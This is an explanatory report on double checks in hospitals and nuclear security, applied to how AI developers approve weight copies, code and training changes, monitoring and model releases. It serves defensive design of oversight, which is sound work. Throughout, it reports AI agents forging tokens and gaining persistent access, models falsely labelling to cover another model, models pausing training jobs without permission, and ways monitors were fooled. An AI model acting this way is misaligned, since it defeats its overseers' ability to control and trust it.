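Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent double check, each nurse works out the answer without hearing the other's result. In a primed double check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "Five milligrams, right?" The second nurse is then more likely to see five milligrams, even if the syringe holds a different dose. An approver who reads a colleague's comment or an AI summary before opening a request is primed in the same way.

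In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) sent observers to follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the 5,140 doses the nurses gave, and explained in detail that the check had to be independent. Of those 3,563 doses, 36 (1%) got an independent check, 92.5% got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none.

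The primed checks didn't measurably reduce errors. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The counts include any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so most errors were minor, but double checks didn't significantly reduce potential severity either. An auditor who counted only completed checks would have found that more than 90% of doses complied.

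Double checks looked more useful when nurses could choose whether to do them. For lower-risk drugs, nurses asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without. They may have asked when a dose worried them, which could make the checks more useful. It is also possible that more careful nurses asked more often and would have made fewer errors anyway.

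Because nurses so rarely checked independently, this study couldn't show whether independent checks work. A later experiment by the same research center, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), tested them. In simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair that had to check independently.

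| Nurses | Errors caught when checking alone | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The independent check helped overall, but only the experienced nurses clearly benefited. The drop among newer nurses could be due to chance. If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 89%. The pairs actually caught 77.7%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6 in the beta factor model, even though the nurses weren't sharing answers.

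One reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The newer nurses caught 26% more errors when working alone than when working as the first checker in a pair. They may have relied on the second nurse to catch whatever they missed. The double check added about five minutes to each set of drugs.

### Do the hospital studies justify double checks?

Experts disagree about the older evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

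The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organization, replied with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019). ISMP counted the study with no significant difference as evidence in favor of double checks. In that study, by Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), pairs of nurses handled a simulated emergency with planted errors. When policy required a double check, seven of 21 pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with two of 22 when it didn't. All the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others.

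The large gap in catching the wrong dose may be a real effect of double checking, but 43 pairs are too few to rule out chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, which could explain part of the gap. Two thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Fatal drug errors are rare, though, so one unit's data might not show a small increase. ISMP agrees that hospitals shouldn't check everything twice, but would keep independent checks for the most dangerous drugs and the most vulnerable steps.

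### Can extra guards reduce security?

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire in three ways.

An extra guard can make up for another guard's failure, but might also be working for the thieves and help them get past all the others. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

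The same can happen with approvals. Suppose a request needs approval from any two people on a list, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of controlling each person's account. With two people on the list, the attacker has one chance in 2,500 of controlling both accounts. With ten, the chance of controlling at least two is about one in 62. Adding an approver whose consent is always required doesn't create this problem.

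Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. This resembles the loafing among nurses. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. For example, a manager might propose a careless data transfer, assuming the security team will catch any problem.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, replied that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed this so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the guards' combined effectiveness is:

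| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the proportional versions more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think everyone stops working. He also pointed out that a larger force can do things a small one can't, such as enforce a two-person rule on its own members, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. Nobody had published data on how strong the effects were, so Bunn suggested measuring them in exercises with mock attackers.

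Other critics thought that Sagan had gone too far. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration by insiders made security worse as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and added to the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that infiltration becomes more likely when a force outgrows its managers' ability to supervise it, so the decline in security partly follows from that assumption.

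The nurse experiment supports Sagan's point about shirking, but the pairs still caught more errors overall than nurses working alone. His warning is therefore best taken as a reason to test an extra check before relying on it.

### The case for software approvals

If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, asking them to approve every routine action wastes their attention. Software can review thousands of actions a day without getting tired. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

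A classifier can also avoid priming. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't influence the classifier's decision by justifying its actions, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic included the explanations and documents, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

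The classifier still missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

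Attackers can look for these weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed synthetic attacks against the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. A classifier may also share blind spots with the agent it reviews if the same company trained both. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, a Claude model often gave false labels to protect another model's behavior.

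Filtering by software doesn't completely solve the problem of fatigue either. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous. In Anthropic's tests on its own staff's work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be 40 a day. A person who reviewed every blocked action would have far fewer requests to read, but only about one in 50 would be a real danger. Anthropic avoids most of this work by sending a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. It involves the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

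Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It makes sense to have software check the frequent actions that staff can easily reverse, so that people can focus on the few they can't.

### When does a human check work?

The reviewer should see few requests, because that leaves more time for each one and gives people less reason to approve them without reading or turn the checks off. But a reviewer who has never seen a bad request may stop expecting one. An organization can counter this by planting harmless fakes among the real requests.

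The reviewer also needs a specific question to answer. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses did their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. Asking "is this right?" makes it easy to say yes. A reviewer who has to look up the destination of a file transfer and type it in can't approve the request at a glance.

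A written policy is not enough to make the second review independent, as the Sydney hospital found. The approval system could hide the first reviewer's decision and comments until the second reviewer has entered an answer. The second reviewer would also need a separate source of facts.

Reviewers also need enough time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons. An organization that names one reviewer for urgent requests, with no substitute, should expect the same shortcuts.

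Finally, a reviewer has to be able to refuse. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses suspected an error but let a more experienced colleague talk them out of acting on it. Giving a junior reviewer a formal veto doesn't remove that pressure, so the reviewer should record a decision before discussing the request with anyone senior. Planted requests can also test whether reviewers will refuse senior people, if some of the requests appear to come from the chief executive.

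## What do AI developers require before high-stakes actions today?

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, and OpenAI described a similar rule in 2024. Both companies handle the approval in software. Anthropic's descriptions of the process don't include a phone call, a meeting or a paper record.

### Two-party control of model weights

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic argued that companies building the most advanced models need two-party control, as in the most secure vaults, which open only to two people with two keys. Under its proposal, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets in for a limited time. Anthropic wanted developers to apply this to every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models.

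The rule it later adopted for itself is narrower. Anthropic published a plan for the weights in October 2024 and had carried it out by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes four steps for an employee who needs the weights:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
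2. The employee gives a reason.
3. A second person authorizes the request when the employee makes it.
4. The access expires automatically.

A thief who steals one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. But Anthropic hasn't said what the second person sees, or whether they approve one particular copy or anything the employee does until the access expires. If the approval covers anything the employee does, the second person is vouching for a colleague rather than a specific action. Anthropic described the rule briefly in two 2026 risk reports and redacted part of each, citing public safety in February and intellectual property in April.

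### Limits on outbound traffic

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it considers more unusual. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, which would give the security team much longer to notice.

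The limit still works if a criminal has deceived both people in the approval process. But a legitimate copy to a new data center needs as much bandwidth as a theft, so someone can probably make exceptions. Anthropic hasn't said who. In 2025 it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights, though the 2023 design would have left no accounts with such access.

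### Which thieves does Anthropic expect to stop?

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not government hackers who target the company specifically or what it calls sophisticated insiders. These insiders have persistent access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. Anyone who can use the two-party process fits that description, so the process may stop a dishonest employee, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will. The company widened the insider exclusion on May 14, 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

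Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order staff to take Claude's weights, although Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage. All three companies run data centers that hold the weights, and they also compete with Anthropic. An Anthropic employee replied that such people count as insiders, so the policy doesn't cover them. Habryka objected that counting them as insiders would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50 or 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000.

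The employee doubted that thousands of people at these companies had authorized access to the weights, but was unsure why the policy defined the group by access to systems rather than to weights. Habryka considered such a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The dispute matters for verification because a second approver at Anthropic can't stop another company's staff from copying the weights without asking.

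### Changes to code

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These contain most of the significant code for infrastructure and model development, but only some research code. Each change to the most sensitive code needs extra reviews and a cryptographic signature. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for errors and for mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does.

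Human review may have become less common since then. Fortune reported in June that Claude Tag now approves many of the product team's code changes.

Checks on the commands that AI agents run are weaker. In the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff's reviews would probably miss even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command as a relevant one. It therefore had another Claude model examine a sample of agents' actions, and that model flagged about 10,000 a week. Other software filtered and summarized the flagged actions, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

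This review happens after the agent has acted. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called such monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions like copying model weights to an outsider.

### Changes to training

Models learn partly by practicing on automatically scored tasks, which Anthropic calls reinforcement learning environments. Changing an environment or its scoring rule changes what the model learns to pursue. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

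In April the company stopped all changes to the environments in its main training runs for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat, and returned them to training only after they had been fixed and had passed a new review.

Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the software's warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It hasn't said whether dismissing one takes two people, a safeguard that would add little work if reviewers rarely need to dismiss warnings.

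### Releasing a model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, keeps the safety levels and their general goals but drops the fixed lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Anthropic now reports using the two-party rule as one of its controls. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic says its methods may change but its protections will remain at least as rigorous.

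The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic has to publish an argument that a release is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is good enough. An April 2026 revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, request an external review of the company's risk reports and requires the Trust to approve the reviewer.

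AI developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap, describes an alignment audit, a check of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For new internal models, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is complete. Anthropic retired this goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered its alignment goals, so the rule may have changed. If it still applies, staff may rely on a model's summaries and code before anyone has finished checking whether the model is trustworthy.

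### The August 2026 risk rating

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". This category covers cases where a model uses its access within an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised the rating to "low".

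Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization during security tests. This happened because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

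ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of the 186 pages, notes that none of the ratings went above "low". The labels are not probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much the risk increased.

The August report also describes a breach by contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models for unauthorized purposes. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any model weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

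The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it can't be an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

### What have outside reviewers found?

METR, one of the groups that investigated the July intrusion at Hugging Face, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It read an unredacted version of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its review in March.

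In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August section behind the higher rating. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against other company records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After its feedback, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

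METR had much more access for a second review, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to a June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026). METR concluded that current models would find evading the monitors very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That conclusion depends on models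 continuing to write down their plans where a monitor can read them.

### Does any step leave the network?

The physical security key is the only low-tech part of Anthropic's approval process for model weights. It makes a stolen password less useful, but employees use it to log in to the same systems that carry the request.

The closest thing to an out-of-band check is in the April 2026 report. Anthropic expects staff investigating an AI incident to notice serious tampering, because they do most of the work themselves and talk at least partly in person. They could then move to a messaging service that is harder for an AI to interfere with. This describes usual practice rather than a required step, and it applies only after someone has become suspicious. Staff report such incidents on the company's Slack, so an agent that could hide messages there might prevent the investigation from starting.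 Anthropic doesn't describe how staff would agree on the new service without using the old one.

Isolated networks would be a bigger change. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks, but in May 2026 it was skeptical that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security. It had mostly tested how much the security measures would slow down work, and had put off the matching physical controls. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. If Anthropic did air-gap the weights, each transfer by hand would be a natural point for a face-to-face check.

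Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had secretly replaced an approved model. The check is a form of content binding, although it relies on software.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI described its approval system in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. An internal service called AccessManager sends each request to the right approvers. By the time of the post, OpenAI had also added GPT-4 to the service to suggest which permissions an employee should request, and people checked the suggestions.

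In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents gained access to tokens for the service that stores the company's passwords and keys. This showed a possible weakness of the design, because anyone who holds an approver's credentials may be able to approve a request without the approver's involvement. OpenAI may have changed its process since 2024.

For releases, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a group of internal safety leaders review the evidence and make a recommendation. Senior executives make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

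Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a company governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. Reviewers who rely on the same document could share its mistakes, as the five managers with the AI-written briefing did.

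Meta's 2025 framework limits access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts and leaves release decisions to senior managers. Meta has published the weights of many of its Llama models for anyone to download. For these models, the decision to release is also a decision to let others copy the weights, and nobody can reverse it.

### The unauthorized change to Grok

A small change to an AI system can have large effects even if its weights stay the same. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

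xAI had a review process for such changes, but the person had gotten around it. In February 2025, after an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI co-founder had said that the employee made the change without asking anyone. A review rule offers little protection if the software accepts a change that nobody has reviewed.

After the May incident, xAI promised three changes:

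- It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they can't easily confirm that the published text is what Grok receives. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, which xAI blamed on an update to separate code that had added outdated instructions to what the chatbot received. Reviewers therefore need to see the complete instructions the model will get, not just the file that usually contains them.

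### RAND's security levels

The standard that developers cite most often for protecting weights comes from RAND, a US research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of protection by the strongest attacker that each can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
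| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND recommended keeping copies of model weights on a small number of controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Google DeepMind has since used RAND's security levels to recommend how well it should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's ASL-3 is hard to place on RAND's scale because it is meant to protect against organized criminals, as level 3 is, but not against the insiders with the most access.

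### Legal and voluntary standards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must also limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, enforce this with multi-factor login, and review that access at least every six months. Multi-factor login mainly verifies who is making a request. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

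METR (2025) has published an example of a safety framework, based mainly on this chapter, that developers can adapt.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Each developer chooses its own methods, so it could comply without requiring a phone call or a second approver.

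In the United States, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February. The commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

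Auditors could ask for information that developers have not made public. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the trust, but not with the public. Its descriptions of the two-party rule don't include how many weight requests employees make or how many the second person refuses, so outsiders can't tell whether the second person is really checking. In a follow-up letter about the July incidents, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions from Congress, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

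## Which checks would suit which AI development decisions?

AI developers make too many decisions to hold a meeting about each one. How much checking a decision deserves depends on how often it comes up, whether staff can undo it, and how much harm it could do.

Developers rarely copy model weights, and they can't take back a copy that reaches a thief. Releases are also rare. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. Developers more often change a training objective or the standing instructions that govern a model's behavior. They can return to an earlier version if they notice a bad change, but by then the model may have written code or training data that went into its successor.

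Some decisions are harder to undo than they look. Staff can turn monitoring back on in a minute, but they will have no record of what happened while it was off. They can revoke an AI agent's permission, but the agent may already have used it to get more access. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents traded a forged administrator token for a properly signed one. By July 4 the agents had a permanent account on the service they had broken into, according to CyberScoop.

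The table matches these decisions to the four families of check. The last two rows show what each family can catch and what it can miss.

| Decision | Two-person rule | Callback | In-person confirmation | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Every copy | To the requester | Every copy to a new site | For the devices that approve the copy |
| Changing a training objective or governing instructions | Every change | If the request is unusual | For a new objective, not for small fixes | For a reference copy of the approved text |
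| Switching off monitoring | Every time | To the person responsible for the monitor | If it will stay off for long | Little use |
| Giving agents standing permissions | For access to weights, monitoring or other agents' permissions | Rarely | Rarely | Limits what any permission can reach |
| Releasing a model | Every release | To the staff who tested it | For the final decision | For a record of which version they tested |
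| Shutting down | Not needed | After the shutdown | Not needed | Little use |
| Restarting after a safety problem | Every time | To the person who stopped it | If nobody knows the cause | Until staff have found the cause |
| Can catch | One dishonest person or stolen account | An impostor using a real account | Cloned voices and hijacked devices | Intruders and agents on the network |
| Can miss | Two people misled by one screen | A requester who is sincere but deceived | A briefing that misleads everyone | A harmful file that someone carries in |

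The row that applies should depend on facts that staff can verify, such as whether the destination is a new site. An AI agent labeled the weight copy "routine replication", so a company that sorted requests by label would have skipped the meeting.

### Standing permissions for agents

Agents need too many permissions for people to review each one, so software has to handle most of them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose that the owner wrote, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and an expiry date. Agents keep following their instructions after the person who gave them has moved on, so each would stop on its expiry date unless someone renewed it.

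The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved agents running. It treats the figure as rough because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they also have a stake in the subject.

Expiry dates help only if renewing a permission takes some thought. An owner who has to renew permissions for 200 agents in one afternoon will probably renew them all. Staggering the dates would help, and so would asking owners to write the purpose again without looking at the old one.

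### Copying the weights, step by step

Suppose the head of infrastructure again wants to copy the newest model to a second data center. A company could combine the four families of check into a procedure like this hypothetical one:

1. The head of infrastructure fills in a paper form by hand with the model's name, the destination, the amount of data, the reason and an expiry time. The destination comes from the signed contract with the data center's owner, not from an email.
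2. The head of infrastructure types every detail except the reason into a handheld device that has no network connection. The device uses a secret key to calculate an eight-digit code from these details, and the code goes on the form.
3. The head of security receives the form and phones the head of infrastructure on the number in a printed directory. The head of infrastructure reads out the details and the code from a second paper copy.
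4. Two reviewers, the head of security and someone who reports to a different manager, separately read the contract, the inspection report and the full chat thread. The inspectors give the report directly to each reviewer. Both reviewers write down a decision before they talk to each other.
5. The head of infrastructure, the two reviewers and the engineer who asked about the inspection meet in a room without phones or laptops. If both reviewers approve, each types the details into their own device and gets a code.
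6. The network equipment that limits outbound traffic checks both reviewers' codes and lets that one transfer through at full speed until the expiry time.
7. The reviewers record the decision in a bound notebook with numbered pages and sign it, even if they refused. Someone else keeps the notebook in a safe.
8. Every three months an auditor asks the telecom company that carries the traffic for a record of large transfers and looks for each one in the notebook. The auditor also rolls dice to choose some past approvals and rereads the original documents.

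The code can be short because an attacker without the key can only guess it. Each guess has one chance in 100 million of being right, and the network equipment can lock after a few wrong codes.

The auditor starts from the telecom company's record because an unauthorized copy would have no entry in the notebook. The random sample is better for detecting careless reviewing than a single theft. If the company approved 40 copies in a year and one relied on a false document, an auditor who reread ten of them would have only a one in four chance of finding it. But if the reviewers had skipped the original documents half the time, the auditor would almost certainly find out.

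### Would the procedure catch a bad request?

A phone call will probably stop an impostor who has hijacked the head of infrastructure's email. If the impostor has also taken over the phone line and cloned the voice, an in-person meeting still requires someone to show up.

An intruder inside the company's systems can alter tickets and summaries, but not the handwritten form, the printed directory or the handheld devices. The network equipment is the weak point, since anyone who controls it can ignore the codes. A separate team should run it, and changes to its software should also need two people.

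A dishonest head of infrastructure would have to deceive or recruit both reviewers. Threats are harder to stop: the Northern Bank robbers succeeded by threatening both officials who held keys. If the company chose the second reviewer by lot on the day of the meeting, criminals would not know in advance whom to threaten.

Suppose the head of infrastructure asks an AI assistant to prepare the form. The assistant enters the wrong destination, and the head of infrastructure copies it. The device produces a valid code for the wrong address, and the two people on the phone agree because they are both looking at that address. Only the comparison with the contract can catch the error, and that fails too if the reviewers read a scan that the assistant found. They need to read the signed paper copy from the company's files or call the data center's owner on a number that the assistant did not supply.

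A form can leave out an important fact without containing anything false. To make omissions visible, the form can ask for specific facts, such as the inspector's name and the date the site passed, which reviewers can fill in by hand from the inspection report.

The procedure is weakest if an AI system influenced the decision months earlier, perhaps by recommending the chosen data center over others, because all the documents could then be genuine. The reviewers would have to ask who first suggested the copy, what the alternatives were, and whether anyone had compared them without the AI system's help.

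### One person can stop, two must agree to start

Mistakenly copying the model weights could lose the company its model, which is worse than the delay from mistakenly refusing. The rules should therefore make it easier to stop a risky activity than to start one. Under an asymmetry rule, any one authorized person can stop the activity, but two must agree to start or resume it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give two precedents. Before a rocket launch, the controller asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it.

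Suppose five people could stop a training run, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a real problem. If any one of them can stop the run alone, the chance that someone does is 83%. If two have to agree, the chance falls to 47%.

The rule also needs a careful definition of stopping. Turning off a monitor stops something but makes the company less safe, so it should take two people, and so should deleting a model or its logs. One person can safely pause a training run only if staff have saved its state and can continue later.

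AI developers' published safety rules don't clearly give anyone the power to narrow a model's use inside the company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined several developers' public documents into a description of a typical company. It found a named official who could widen a model's internal use before an audit, but none who could narrow it. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

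The rule might have helped in the July 2026 intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop the test after the June alert. The rule would not have forced them to stop it, but it would have let any other authorized person who was worried do so.

The requirement for resuming might have made a bigger difference when OpenAI restarted the tests in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the agents built a new message board within days of the restart. If two people had first had to explain in writing what the agents had used the old board for, they might have realized that nobody knew.

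### Can people abuse the power to stop?

An employee with a grudge or an intruder with a stolen account could repeatedly halt the company's work. AI agents might do so too. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, most models sometimes paused a training job or changed its files without permission because they disagreed with it.

Honest mistakes also add up. If each of the five people has a 1% chance of stopping the run by mistake on any given day, a false stop will happen about once every 20 days. If two people had to agree to stop the run, a false stop would happen about once every three years.

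Rosenbacke and colleagues propose outside supervisors who could halt certain actions at AI companies, with safeguards against abuse. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it. The company would have a right to a fast appeal, and anyone who overrode a stop would have to record their name and reason.

Inside a company, a stop that expired automatically would be risky, because an attacker could wait for it to end. A safer rule would have each stop trigger a review within a day. Two people who don't report to the manager of the halted project would decide whether to resume it. They would have to answer the objection in writing, but the person who stopped the work could not block it forever.

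When someone asks to stop work, staff can also halt it immediately and then call the person back to confirm the request. A thief using a stolen account would cause only a short delay. The company should let people stop work, but let AI agents do so on their own only in narrow cases, such as blocking their own next command.

Frequent false stops could still lead reviewers to resume work without thinking. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. They also want independent observers present when companies test the power to stop work.

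### What can AI developers learn from personnel security?

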